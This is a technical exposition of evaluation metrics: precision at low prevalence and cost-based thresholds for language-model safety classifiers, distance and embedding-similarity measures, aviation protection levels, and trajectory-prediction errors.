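A threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate on one kind of input may give a very different rate on another. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. The developers, at Google DeepMind, set the thresholds on short prompts. One probe flagged 1.1% of short harmless coding prompts but 82% of very long ones at the same threshold. Another missed 14% of short attack prompts and 99% of long ones. The ROC curve stays the same if only the proportion of harmful requests changes, but not if the requests become longer or harder to classify.

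### Precision when the hazard is rare

Recall and the false positive rate each describe one class, so testers can measure them on a set with any mix of the two. To find the precision in real use, they also need the prevalence, the share of all cases that are positive. The filter correctly flags a share of all requests equal to recall × prevalence, and wrongly flags a share equal to false positive rate × (1 − prevalence). Precision is the first of these divided by their sum:

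precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

This is Bayes' rule, applied to the probability that a request is harmful given that the filter flagged it. With 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, it gives these results:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Correct flags per million requests | False alarms per million requests | Precision |
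|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 10,000 | 97.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 19,998 | 0.45% |

A developer who tested this filter on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests could truthfully report a precision of 98%. But if 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful in real use, the same filter raises 222 false alarms for every correct flag.

The rule is easy to work out mentally when written as odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by recall divided by the false positive rate, which here is 90 / 2 = 45. Odds of 1 to 99 become 45 to 99, a probability of 31%. Odds of 1 to 9,999 become 45 to 9,999, a probability of 0.45%.

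For rare hazards, developers can raise precision far more by reducing false alarms than by catching more hazards. If 1 in 10,000 outputs is hazardous and the false positive rate is 2%, raising recall from 90% to 100% increases precision only from 0.45% to 0.50%. To make half the flags correct while keeping 90% recall, developers would have to cut the false positive rate to 0.009%.

How rare harmful cases are depends on the policy and the users. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the safety document that accompanies the model, OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs will not violate its harassment policy, even without other safeguards. That leaves about 1 violation in 2,100 outputs. If a filter with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate screened those outputs, about 2% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI also could not measure the prevalence by counting the filter's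 flags, because the filter would flag 2.04% of outputs at that prevalence and 2.00% if there were no violations.

### What low precision means for human reviewers

Many developers send flagged cases to people rather than blocking them automatically. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and its filter sends about 20,100 of them to reviewers. At two minutes per case, a reviewer gets through 240 in an eight-hour shift, so the service needs about 84 reviewers, each of whom sees roughly one harmful request a day. A reviewer who dismissed every case without reading it would be right 99.6% of the time, so it would be hard to tell from reviewers' accuracy that they had stopped reading.

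The developers can raise the threshold and accept more misses, or they can put a second, more accurate classifier between the filter and the reviewers. Cunningham and colleagues tested a two-stage system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe that uses little computation monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges were harmful and the probe passed on every harmful one, about 1 in 550 of the exchanges that reached the larger classifier would be harmful. A false positive rate of 5% is acceptable in the first stage because a false alarm there uses some computation but doesn't block anyone.

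A confusion matrix may not show how much work a system creates for human reviewers. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a system that screens traffic between language models and the tools they use, and can deny a request or refer it to a person. For the same run, recall is 94.77% and the false positive rate 11.70% if referrals count as flags, but 0.80% and 1.51% if only denials do. The paper reports that 68.5% of the traffic went to a reviewer, and concludes that this would rule the system out of most deployments. That may overstate the problem, because the reported rates imply that more than two thirds of the test traffic was malicious. If attacks were rare, the share of referrals would fall towards the false positive rate, to roughly 1 request in 9 or 10, which is still far too many for most services to review by hand.

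### Choosing a threshold by expected cost

To choose a threshold, developers have to weigh misses against false alarms. The rule for choosing one is simple if the score is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 2% of requests with a score of 0.02 are harmful, and likewise for every other score.

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful. If the filter flags it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. If the filter lets it through, the expected cost is p × the cost of a miss. Correct verdicts cost nothing. Flagging is cheaper when

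p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the filter should flag a request when its probability of being harmful is above 50%. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1/51, or about 2%, so the filter should flag even some requests that are very probably harmless.

Prevalence doesn't appear in this rule because a calibrated probability already reflects it. But a score that is calibrated on a test set stops being calibrated when the prevalence changes. Suppose a filter gives a request a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, on a test set where half the requests are harmful. In traffic where 1 in 100 requests is harmful, the odds for the same request are 9 to 99, or 8%. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, they are 9 to 9,999, or 0.09%. With a threshold of 2%, the filter should flag the request when 1 in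 100 is harmful and let it through when 1 in 10,000 is. This correction assumes that harmful and harmless requests each look the same in use as in the test, which may not be true.

Without calibrated probabilities, developers can try every threshold on labelled cases and choose the one with the lowest expected cost per request:

expected cost = prevalence × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate × cost of a false alarm

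Using no filter is sometimes better than using one. If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful and a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate has an expected loss per request equivalent to 0.0205 false alarms, compared with 0.005 for never flagging. The filter raises 222 false alarms for every harmful request it catches, so it is worth using only if a miss is more than 222 times as bad as a false alarm.

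### Cost curves

Developers who are unsure how common a hazard is, or how serious each kind of error is, can compare filters across all the possible values. Chris Drummond and Robert Holte described a graph for this in 2006, called the cost curve. *Two Quantitative Methods for Measuring and Comparing the Performance of Binary Classifiers* (Petty, 2025) applied it in US Army-sponsored research on machine learning for safety-critical uses.

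Imagine a system that gets every case wrong. The horizontal axis, x, is the share of that system's cost that would come from misses, so it rises when hazards become more common or misses become more expensive. The vertical axis, y, is a classifier's expected cost as a fraction of the cost of getting everything wrong. Each classifier at a fixed threshold is a straight line:

y = miss rate × x + false positive rate × (1 − x)

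The line starts at the false positive rate on the left and ends at the miss rate on the right. The line for "never flag" rises from 0 to 1, and the line for "always flag" falls from 1 to 0. At any value of x, the choice with the lowest line has the smallest expected loss.

The original filter from the previous section has a miss rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 2%. The quieter filter has a miss rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. Their lines cross at x = 0.057. The table converts this crossing, and those with the two trivial lines, into how bad a miss must be, measured in false alarms, for each choice to have the lowest expected loss.

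| Cheapest choice | If 1 in 100 requests is harmful | If 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Never flag | less than 0.3 | less than 33 |
| Quieter filter | 0.3 to 6 | 33 to 600 |
| Original filter | 6 to 970 | 600 to 98,000 |
| Flag everything | more than 970 | more than 98,000 |

A team that tested both filters on a set with 1% harmful requests might choose the original one because it judged a miss to be at least as bad as 50 false alarms. If only 1 in 10,000 real requests is harmful, the filter that flags fewer requests is better under the same weighting, even though neither filter's error rates have changed.

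### Safety scores

Petty also examined the safety score, which Salman and colleagues proposed in 2020 for machine learning in security. It gives each cell of the confusion matrix a weight between 0 and 1 and divides the weighted correct results by the weighted total:

safety score = (w_TP × TP + w_TN × TN) / (w_TP × TP + w_TN × TN + w_FP × FP + w_FN × FN)

Experts estimate the cost of each kind of result, including correct ones, and scale these costs to get the weights. Petty notes that the original score applies only to the prevalence in the test set. His version replaces the four counts with those expected at a prevalence the user chooses, which it calculates from the miss rate and the false positive rate. He also extends the method to several classes, with a weight for each cell of the larger matrix.

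Petty says Salman and colleagues didn't explain how to estimate the weights. He suggests starting from MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, which sorts harms into four severity categories. In his hypothetical example, a false positive is catastrophic (weight 0.90), a miss is critical (0.09), a true positive is marginal (0.009) and a true negative is negligible (0.001). A false positive is the worst result because the positive class in his example is a military target, so a false positive means mistaking something else for a target.

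For the chatbot filter, a miss should have the largest weight. Swapping the two error weights gives the original filter a safety score of 0.28 and the quieter one 0.22, which is a sensible order if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. But if the weight for letting a harmless request through rose from 0.001 to 0.01, the original filter's score would rise from 0.28 to 0.78, so a heavier penalty would make the filter look safer. If correct results carry no penalty, as is usually assumed, every filter that makes any mistakes scores zero. Petty warns that weights of zero can make the score uninformative or lead to division by zero, and that negative weights can also cause such a division. Expected cost has none of these problems, so it is hard to see what the safety score adds.

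### Are the costs too hard to state?

The objection from the previous section, that nobody knows how much harm a miss does, applies to all these methods. Sorting harms into severity categories doesn't really solve this, since someone still has to decide that one category is ten times as bad as the next. But any choice of threshold implies some view of that harm, even if nobody tries to estimate it.

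Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimizing a weighted average of error rates. They gave miss rates a weight of 5 and the false positive rate on ordinary requests a weight of 50. The false positive rate on harmless cybersecurity requests that resemble attacks got a weight of only 2, because the developers were willing to flag some of those. These weights apply to rates, so the relative importance of a single miss also depends on how rare attacks are. If 1 in 10,000 requests is an attack, the weights imply that a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm on an ordinary request.

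An earlier version of the metric gave miss rates a weight of 1, which would make a miss about 200 times as bad. The developers raised the weight after they saw extremely high miss rates. With the higher weight, the probe they selected for further experiments missed 8.6% of short attack prompts instead of 16.7%, but wrongly flagged 0.7% of short coding prompts instead of 0.2%. Some of the difference may come from the training run, since they picked the best of 100 runs under each set of weights. Still, adjusting the weights after seeing the error rates is probably easier than putting a price on a cyberattack in advance.

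In the cost-curve table, too, a rough estimate is often enough. At 1 in 10,000, anyone who believes that a miss is as bad as 50 to 500 false alarms should choose the quieter filter. The objection is much stronger for catastrophic harms. Most people who ask how to make a nerve agent could never do it, but one of them might kill thousands, so reasonable estimates of how bad a miss is could easily span all four rows. It then seems better to set the highest tolerable false positive rate and maximize recall within it, as Sharma and colleagues did. Setting that limit also means weighing misses against false alarms, but developers can at least estimate how many users it will affect.

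### Published rates for language model classifiers

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 give rates for classifiers that developers built to screen their own models.

| System | Harmful test cases | Share caught | Harmless test cases | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5,681 curated attempts to get chemical-weapons information | Over 95%, including refusals by the model | 5,000 conversations from real traffic | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
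| Two-stage system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not labelled in the traffic test | Not measured on traffic | One month of real traffic, including any harmful queries | 0.05% |
| Selected probe, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 918 curated short attack prompts | 91.4% | 33,132 short prompts, partly from real traffic | 0.7% |

The 95% that Sharma and colleagues report is the share of attempts that failed against the whole system, including those the model itself refused, so it is not the recall of their classifiers. The model alone blocked 14%. If it behaved the same way with the classifiers in place, the classifiers stopped about 94% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The attempts used methods absent from the classifiers' training data, but the researchers also used these attempts to choose the thresholds, so the result may be slightly too favourable.

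The additional refusals amount to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations. This average understates the effect on chemists, because the researchers found a more noticeable rise in false positives on chemistry-related questions. An earlier prototype tuned for robustness refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% in a shadow deployment, where the classifiers ran on real traffic without affecting the answers. The figure is the share of all queries that the system flagged. It isn't strictly a false positive rate, but if harmful queries are rare, the false positive rate can't be much higher. If 1 in 10,000 queries were harmful, at most a fifth of the flags could be correct, even with perfect recall.

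The paper compares its 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But its own version of the older design flagged only 0.073% of production traffic, so most of the improvement probably doesn't come from the new design. The harmful cases came from a separate set of about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack the system. With a threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the best single probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. An attack succeeds only if the model gives a harmful answer and the probe fails to flag it, so this figure isn't a miss rate. Attacks that the model refused lower it even if the probe didn't flag them.

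Kramár and colleagues report separate rates for each kind of prompt. Their harmless test prompts include real coding traffic with personal information removed, and cybersecurity experts or language models wrote the attacks. The paper lists 918 short attack prompts for testing, but no whole number of misses out of 918 gives the published miss rate of 8.58%, so the researchers probably scored a slightly different number of prompts.

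The selected probe missed 8.6% of short attack prompts, 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and 42% of 431 attacks that a language model had rewritten to avoid detection. It flagged 6.7% of short harmless cybersecurity requests that resembled attacks, almost ten times its rate on ordinary coding prompts. The paper's main metric combines these rates into a test error of 2.64%, which is low mainly because false positives on ordinary requests have ten times the weight of misses.

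## Euclidean distance as an error measure and as a similarity score

When an output is a list of numbers, testers can score it by its distance from the reference value. The Euclidean distance between an output x and a reference value y, each with n coordinates, is

d = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + ... + (xₙ − yₙ)²)

Suppose ceiling cameras in a warehouse locate a drone at (12.0, 5.0, 1.5) m, while the drone's own software puts it at (12.3, 4.6, 1.5) m. The differences are 0.3, −0.4 and 0 m. Their squares add up to 0.09 + 0.16 + 0 = 0.25 m², so the Euclidean distance between the two positions is √0.25 = 0.5 m.

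Euclidean distance doesn't show the direction of an error. The result would also be 0.5 m if the drone were half a metre lower than its software estimated, which is worse when people are walking underneath. If errors in some directions are more dangerous than in others, testers should report the errors in those directions separately.

### Coordinates with different units

The drone also estimates its heading, and is off by 2 degrees. If testers add this as a fourth coordinate, the distance becomes √(0.25 + 4) = 2.06. In radians, 2 degrees is 0.035, and the distance is 0.501. The same heading error makes up 94% of the sum of squares in degrees but 0.5% in radians.

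The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. A second drone with a position error of 1 m and a heading error of 1 degree scores 1.41 with heading in degrees, better than the first drone's 2.06. With heading in radians, it scores 1.00, worse than the first drone's 0.501.

The simplest remedy is to report separate scores for position (0.5 m) and heading (2 degrees) and set a limit for each. Testers who need a single number can standardize the errors by dividing each one by a typical error for that coordinate, usually the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 m for each position coordinate and 1 degree for the heading, the drone's errors are 1.2, 1.6, 0 and 2 standard deviations. The distance is then √(1.44 + 2.56 + 0 + 4) = 2.83, and it doesn't depend on the units used to measure the errors.

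Dividing a system's errors by their own standard deviations makes the score unsuitable for comparing that system with another. If all of a drone's errors doubled, their standard deviations would double too, and the score would stay the same. Dividing by fixed tolerances, such as 1 m and 5 degrees, avoids this problem.

### Mahalanobis distance

Standardizing ignores correlations between the errors. The drone might usually be wrong in both horizontal coordinates at once, with both estimates too high or both too low. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced a distance in 1936 that takes this into account:

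d_M = √((x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y))

S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate's error varies and how the errors vary together. This form assumes that the errors average zero. For two coordinates with standardized errors u and v and correlation ρ, it becomes

d_M² = (u² − 2ρuv + v²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the correlation is 0.8. An error of (0.3, 0.4) m and the drone's actual error of (0.3, −0.4) m both have a Euclidean distance of 0.5 m, with components 1.2 and 1.6 standard deviations in size. But the actual error has a Mahalanobis distance of 4.4, compared with 1.6 for the other, because the two components usually have the same sign.

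Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an error is, which has little to do with how much damage the error does. A drone that is half a metre too close to a shelf will hit the shelf whether or not the error was typical. It is more useful for checking a system that estimates its own uncertainty. If the errors are normally distributed and S is correct, a distance above 1.6 should occur in about 28% of cases and one above 4.4 in about 1 in 18,000. If testers often see distances above 4.4, the system is probably underestimating its uncertainty.

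### Angles and positions on a globe

Headings of 359° and 1° are 2° apart, but subtracting them gives 358°. For two headings a and b between 0° and 360°, the correct difference is the smaller of |a − b| and 360° − |a − b|. For orientation in three dimensions, testers usually measure the error as the angle of the single rotation that turns the estimated orientation into the reference one.

Latitude and longitude are angles too, and a degree of each can cover a different distance. A degree of latitude is about 111 km everywhere, but a degree of longitude shrinks from about 111 km at the equator to 56 km at 60° north, the latitude of Oslo, because the meridians converge towards the poles. An error of 0.001° in longitude is therefore about 111 m at the equator and 56 m in Oslo. Over long distances, testers use the great-circle distance, the shortest path along the Earth's surface. Over a few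 kilometres, they can convert both positions to metres east and north of a nearby point and apply the Euclidean formula.

### Average errors and rare large ones

A test produces many distances, and testers have to summarize them. Suppose robot A has 99 errors of 0.1 m and one of 10 m, while robot B is off by 0.2 m every time.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Root mean square | 1.0 m | 0.20 m |
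| Median | 0.1 m | 0.2 m |
| 95th percentile | 0.1 m | 0.2 m |
| 99th percentile | 0.1 m | 0.2 m |
| Maximum | 10 m | 0.2 m |

The root mean square is the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so B scores better on this measure, but A's value of 1.0 m isn't close to any error that A made. The mean is the same for both robots, and A scores better on the median and both percentiles.

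If a robot hits a shelf whenever it is off by more than 0.5 m, collisions will occur in 1% of cases with A and never with B. The safety requirement should limit how often errors exceed 0.5 m, say to 1 in 1,000, which is equivalent to requiring a 99.9th percentile error of at most 0.5 m. The 95th percentile is not useful here because it doesn't show how large the worst 5% of errors are.

A limit on the mean or the root mean square also restricts large errors, but only weakly. To guarantee that at most 1 in 1,000 errors exceeds 0.5 m, the mean alone would have to be no more than 0.5 mm, or the root mean square alone no more than 1.6 cm. Robot B fails both tests although it is safe.

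The maximum would be the best measure if it covered all future use, but a test is only a sample and may contain none of the rare large errors. The maximum also tends to grow with the size of the test, so a team could lower it by testing less.

The mean and the root mean square are still reasonable for comparing versions of a model during development, when a few hundred cases can't show much about the tail of the error distribution. But developers often choose a metric out of habit. In 24% of the 138 competitions that Reinke and colleagues analysed, the organizers based their choice on common practice in the field.

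### Turning a distance into a similarity score

Some developers prefer a score that rises as the output improves, from 0 to 1. Three common conversions are:

- 1 / (1 + d)
- exp(−d² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly the score falls
- 1 − d / d_max, where d_max is the distance that scores zero

All three give 1 for a perfect output. For the drone's error of 0.5 m, they give very different results.

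| Conversion | Score for an error of 0.5 m | Largest error that scores 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / (1 + d), d in metres | 0.67 | 25 cm |
| 1 / (1 + d), d in centimetres | 0.02 | 0.25 cm |
| exp(−d² / 2σ²), σ = 0.5 m | 0.61 | 33 cm |
| 1 − d / d_max, d_max = 10 m | 0.95 | 2 m |

The first conversion adds a distance to a pure number, so the score depends on the unit. The other two avoid this by dividing by σ or d_max, but someone has to choose that value. Setting d_max to the largest error in the test is a poor choice, because one very large error then raises all the other scores. For robot A, d_max would be 10 m, so each of the 99 errors of 0.1 m would score 0.99, whereas with a d_max of 0.2 m each would score 0.5.

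A pass mark of 0.8 therefore sets a distance limit, which the last column gives. An engineer can defend a limit of 25 cm by pointing out that the aisle leaves 30 cm on each side of the robot, but would find it much harder to defend 0.8 without first converting it to a distance. If testers only need to decide whether an output is close enough, as when they match a detected object to a reference object, they may as well state the limit in metres.

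Averaging similarity scores is worse than averaging distances. With the first conversion in metres, robot A has a higher average similarity than robot B, 0.90 against 0.83, despite its 10 m error. This is because similarity can't fall below zero, so large errors receive nearly the same score. An error of 10 m scores 0.09 and an error of 1 km scores 0.001, so the additional 990 m lowers the score by less than 0.1.

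### Distances between long vectors

Some outputs, such as a chatbot's answers, have no physical unit like metres in which to express the error. To compare an answer with a reference answer, many developers use an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Training puts the vectors of texts with related meanings close together. Developers usually compare the vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle θ between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

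Many systems scale every vector to length 1. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance then contain the same information:

d² = 2 − 2 cos θ

For vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.6 corresponds to a distance of 0.89, and a cosine of 0.96 to a distance of 0.28. Both measures rank any set of texts in the same order, so switching from one to the other won't help. The rankings can differ when the vectors have different lengths. For example, (1, 0) and (10, 0) have a cosine of 1 but are 9 apart.

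More elaborate geometry doesn't necessarily help either. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) examined software that mapped unit vectors into a curved, "hyperbolic" space before measuring the distances between them. He showed that this can't change the order of the results, because the hyperbolic distance always rises with the Euclidean distance.

Distances between points can also become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. In a square with sides of length 1, the distance between two random points averages 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.25. In a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of the same length, the average is about 12.9, but the standard deviation is still only 0.24, under 2% of the average. A point's nearest neighbor is therefore hardly closer than the other points.

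Kevin Beyer and colleagues gave a general condition for this in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (1999). If the standard deviation of the distances becomes negligible relative to their average as dimensions are added, the ratio between the farthest and the nearest distance approaches 1. Independent coordinates with the same distribution, as in the cube, meet the condition. Data may not meet it if they form well-separated clusters or vary in only a few ways despite having many coordinates. Texts probably resemble such data, since the coordinates of an embedding are far from independent and texts on one topic tend to cluster. The theorem is therefore a weak reason to reject embeddings. A better reason is that two texts may be close without agreeing.

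### Whether embeddings notice a negation or a changed number

Frias tested a "drift guard", which checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original. It raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between the two falls below 0.60. He gave it 56 edits that changed the meaning, and it caught none of them. One edit replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" in an instruction about participants with chest tightness, and the cosine similarity was 0.9608.

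The lowest cosine for any of the 56 edits was 0.832, so the threshold was too low, but raising it wouldn't have solved the problem. Fifteen harmless rewordings had cosines between 0.869 and 0.993, much the same range as the harmful edits. Even the best threshold, chosen with knowledge of the answers, gave a balanced accuracy of no more than 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The guard was worst on changed quantities and on edits that weakened an obligation, such as "must" to "should". On a set of edits from a separate writing session, the area under the ROC curve was 0.067 for changed quantities, so the instruction with the wrong quantity was scored as closer to the original than a faithful rewording in about 93% of comparisons. The area for negations was 0.442, which is nearer to chance.

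Frias attributes this to how people write. Reversing an instruction often takes one word, while rephrasing it can change nearly all of them. In his examples, natural reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original, while full restatements shared about 6%. When he compared reversals with paraphrases that had the same word overlap, the two strongest of nine embedding setups separated them fairly well, with areas of 0.79 to 0.90. Embeddings can evidently represent negation, but wording has a larger effect in ordinary text.

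Putting one of the strong models into the guard didn't help. Frias also tried adding word overlap as a second input, which scored 0.750 on one set of edits but 0.533, close to chance, on the set from the separate session. His study had only one annotator, one deployed system and ten pairs of texts for each combination of conditions, so the exact rates may not carry over to other software.

Larger tests support the finding about quantities. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to help write 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the answers might mention a 20% stake and a 5% stake. An embedding model passed if it placed the correct answer closer to the question than the wrong one. Thirteen models averaged 54% across various number formats, compared with 50%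 for guessing. The best result for any single model and format was 74%, on numbers such as 0.8.

*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) compared the similarity of number embeddings with the numbers' similarity in spelling and in size. In 19 of 24 models, embedding similarity followed spelling more closely than size. This would be a serious flaw in a check on drug doses, because 10 mg is spelled more like 100 mg than like 9 mg. Neither paper tested doses, but there is little reason to expect the models to do better on them.

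*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a single example of negation with another model. Inserting "not" into a long sentence about research grants gave a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original, while a harmless two-word change gave 0.96. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the usual definition of text similarity in research depends mainly on whether two texts share a topic. By that definition, a sentence and its negation are similar, and a model that gives them a high score works as its developers intended.

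Developers nevertheless use these scores to decide whether answers are correct. LlamaIndex, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, includes a grader that by default accepts an answer if its cosine similarity to the reference answer is at least 0.8. On Frias's texts, the grader accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding setup. He also found thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95 in the code of nine similarity checks from various projects. The checks had different purposes, but the range suggests that developers agree little on what a given cosine means.

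A dose is a number with a unit, so testers can extract it from the text and compare it directly with the reference dose. For negation, *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) recommends fixed categories. Its example is "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour", which fall into different categories but may have very similar embeddings.

Having a model read both texts and judge whether they agree isn't reliable either. In *MedFabric* (2026), a detector that checked medical statements against a source passage caught 76.5% of changed numbers and doses but only 58.8% of negations. In *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025), Llama 3.1 tended to give overly high scores to pairs of radiology reports that differed by one negation.

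### How aviation bounds a position error

Testers can calculate a distance only when they have a reference value. An aircraft on approach has none, since its pilot would not need satellite navigation if the true position were already available on board. Aviation engineers therefore require the navigation system to report an upper limit on its error with each position.

Civil aviation distinguishes accuracy from integrity, the trust a user can place in a position. According to Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), accuracy is usually defined by the 95th percentile of position error, while integrity requirements concern percentiles from 99.999% to 99.9999999%. Integrity also includes warning the pilot in time when the system isn't safe to use.

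The **alert limit** is the largest error that an operation can tolerate without a warning. *The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO* (Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset, 2006) lists the limits for each phase of flight. An aircraft en route may be off by up to 4 nautical miles horizontally because there is plenty of space around it. One type of approach with vertical guidance has limits of 40 m horizontally and 50 m vertically. The most demanding approach listed has a vertical limit of 10 to 15 m.

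The **protection level** is the system's own bound on its error, which the receiver recalculates continually. It starts with an estimate of the uncertainty in each satellite's signal, based partly on data from ground stations. The receiver combines these estimates according to where the satellites are in the sky, which gives a standard deviation σ for the vertical position. The vertical protection level is then

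VPL = 5.33 × σ

A normally distributed error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations, in either direction, about once in 10 million times. The standard allows this failure rate for the vertical bound during one approach.

The receiver compares the protection level with the alert limit. If σ is 4 m, the protection level is 21 m and the pilot can continue an approach with a 50 m limit. If σ rises to 10 m, the protection level is 53 m and the service becomes unavailable for that approach, even if the actual error is only 3 m. The following cases are possible with an alert limit of 50 m:

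| Actual error | Protection level | Does the pilot get a warning? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 21 m | No | Normal operation |
| 3 m | 53 m | Yes | Service unavailable, though the error is small |
| 30 m | 21 m | No | Misleading information |
| 60 m | 21 m | No | Hazardously misleading information |

In the last two cases, the error exceeds the bound the system claimed and the pilot doesn't know it. Navipedia calls this hazardous only if the error also exceeds the alert limit. If "error above the alert limit" is the positive class, the last row is a false negative and the second row is a false positive. A more cautious formula for the protection level would produce fewer false negatives and more false positives.

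Testers can check the bound by placing receivers at surveyed points, whose known positions serve as reference values. The US Federal Aviation Administration does this for WAAS, a system that improves GPS for aircraft over North America. Its *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) covers October to December 2025. At most sites, the 95th percentile of vertical error was between 1 and 2 m. At Iqaluit in northern Canada, it was 2.3 m, but the largest vertical error there was 11.13 m, during a disturbance of the upper atmosphere on 3 December. The protection level at that moment was about four times as large, so the error stayed within the bound.

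No error at any site exceeded 38% of its protection level while the approach service with the 50 m limit was available. The FAA has recorded no hazardously misleading information since WAAS opened to the public in August 2000. The FAA's definition is stricter than Navipedia's because it includes any error that exceeds the protection level for more than 6.2 seconds, even if the error stays below the alert limit.

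The wide margin somewhat reduces availability. In Kansas City, 95% of vertical errors were below about 1 m, yet the protection level reached 20 m. At Iqaluit, the approach service was unavailable 3.3% of the time, mostly when the position was probably good enough to use.

Even this record is too short to prove the required failure rate of 1 in 10 million by counting. Roturier and colleagues treat errors as independent if they are at least six minutes apart, so 25 years of measurements at one site give only about 2.2 million independent samples. Combining sites helps less than it seems to, because an atmospheric disturbance affects many of them at once.

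The safety argument therefore depends on the error model behind the factor of 5.33. Roturier and colleagues acknowledge that real errors may not have the tails of a normal distribution or average zero. If nothing is known about the shape of the distribution, a factor of 5.33 guarantees only that at most 3.5% of errors exceed the bound. The international panel that set the standard found no general solution and left each system's designers to show that their values of σ were large enough. This would be even harder for a neural network that estimates position from camera images, because its developers have no physical model of its errors and an unfamiliar scene could produce a very large one.

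A paper on the lessons of WAAS, hosted by the National Academies, considers threat models the most important lesson and the one the early work most lacked. These models describe the events that could make an error exceed its bound. The paper also stresses that the bound must hold for every set of satellites an aircraft is allowed to use. Tossaint, Samson and colleagues (2006) show why in *The Stanford-ESA Integrity Diagram*. A receiver can average out a bad signal from one satellite when it tracks all the visible satellites, but not when it has lost track of several others. They recalculated the error and its bound, called the protection level, every second for every combination of four or more satellites. On one day in the Canary Islands, the error of a European test system that was not approved for safety-critical use never exceeded the bound with all satellites in view, but it did so a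 huge number of times among the smaller combinations.

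## Scoring predicted paths by distance

A self-driving car has to plan around where other road users will be in a few seconds as well as where they are now. Its prediction software takes the recent positions of each pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle, usually with a map, and outputs a path, a list of expected positions at fixed time steps. Software called the planner then chooses a route and speed to keep the car clear of those positions.

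Testers score the predictions on recordings of real traffic. They give the software the first second or two of a recording, let it predict the next few seconds, and use the road user's recorded positions during those seconds as the reference values.

### Average, final and best-of-k errors

The displacement error e at one time step is the Euclidean distance between the predicted and the recorded position. For a path with T time steps, testers usually report two figures:

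- **Average displacement error (ADE)** = (e₁ + e₂ + ... + e_T) / T
- **Final displacement error (FDE)** = e_T

Suppose the software predicts where a car will be in 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds, and is off by 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 m. The average displacement error is 3.0 / 4 = 0.75 m, and the final displacement error is 1.6 m.

Errors tend to grow the further ahead the software predicts, so neither figure means much unless testers also state how far ahead it predicted. In *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts how drivers steer around a crash that blocks their lane. Its average error was 0.02 m over one second and 0.71 m over five.

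Most predictors output several guesses for each road user, typically six, each with a confidence. Testers often score only the guess closest to the recorded path. The resulting errors are called best-of-k errors, where k is the number of guesses, and are written as minADE and minFDE.

Papers differ on which guess is the closest. Suppose a predictor makes two guesses for the same car:

| | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | Average error | Final error |
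|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess A | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | 0.8 m | 1.6 m | 0.75 m | 1.6 m |
| Guess B | 1.0 m | 1.4 m | 1.5 m | 1.3 m | 1.3 m | 1.3 m |

*Recover to Predict* (2026) takes the minimum of each measure separately, so the best-of-2 average error is 0.75 m, from guess A, and the final error is 1.3 m, from guess B. *LANet* (2025), which follows the rules of the driving dataset Argoverse 2, picks the guess with the smallest final error and uses it for both measures. Here that is guess B, so the average error becomes 1.3 m.

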